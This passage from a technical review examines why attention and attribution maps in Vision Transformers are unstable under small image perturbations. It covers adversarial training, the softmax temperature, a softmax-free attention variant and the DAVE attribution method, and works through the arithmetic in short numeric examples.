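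They displayed the class token's attention separately for each head in the last layer. In the ordinary DeiT-S, the maps were mostly sparse and looked alike. In the adversarially trained version, they concentrated on the object, and different heads picked out different parts of it. The ordinary XCiT-S also had strong activations at seemingly random patches, but the adversarially trained version did not.

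Croce and Hein judged these maps by eye, on unaltered images, but a map that clearly outlines a dog may still be easy to change with an attack. They measured how well the models' predictions withstood attacks, not how much the attention maps changed, so their result is not direct evidence about the maps' stability.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared training techniques and concluded that those that stabilize gradient maps often do not stabilize attention maps, because lower curvature does not limit how concentrated the attention can become.

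### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

One way to make attention less concentrated is to raise the softmax temperature $T$, the number that divides all the attention scores before the softmax. In the earlier two-patch example, scores of 2 and 0 gave weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With $T = 4$, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so swapping the scores changes each weight by 0.24 instead of 0.76. But Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that a high temperature makes the map too even to be very informative, and that changing the temperature after training can also harm the predictions.

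Their modified model removes the softmax, which avoids forcing the attention to become even. It applies a simple function $\phi$ to the queries and keys separately and multiplies the results. A large learning rate steadied only some of this model's attention maps, and the benefit depended strongly on the choice of $\phi$, with GELU working well. On STL-10, which has few training images, the maps became steadier for images the model had trained on, but steadying them for new images was harder.

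Mehrpanah and colleagues present the modified attention as a test of their theory, not a finished remedy. Unlike the studies of DDS, they attacked the maps directly, but they did not ensure that the label stayed the same.

Another approach keeps the Transformer and changes the attribution method. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the observation that each layer of a Vision Transformer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. The gradient of such a layer has two parts. For a single number, with $f(x) = g(x)\,x$, it is

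$$f'(x) = g(x) + g'(x)\,x$$

The first part is the weight the layer applies, and the second measures how quickly that weight changes. With $g(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the weight stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near $x = 1$ the gradient swings between about −9 and 11. DAVE drops the second part, which removes this source of instability.

DAVE then takes the remaining weights from 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates each result back to the original position, and averages them. It multiplies the averaged weights by the pixel values to produce the final map. On DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, DAVE scored 66 per cent on a test of whether the map highlights the right region, compared with 54 per cent for the best competing method. On the standard ViT, its lead was only 60 per cent to 58.

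Wróbel and colleagues call the maps stable, but their main tests measure location and the effect of deleting pixels. In the deletion test, "stable" means that the model remains confident as the least important pixels are removed. One illustration shows that DAVE's maps stay consistent when the image is rotated by 5 degrees and shifted slightly, which is encouraging but doesn't test adversarial perturbation.

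Dropping the second part of the gradient also fails to fix one weakness of attention. As in the two-patch example, a perturbation can swap attention weights without changing the layer's output. DAVE treats those weights as part of what the layer actually does, so before averaging, the credit would move from one patch to the other with the weights. Averaging over noise and small rotations might undo a swap that occurs only for one exact image, but an attacker could search for a perturbation that still works after averaging.
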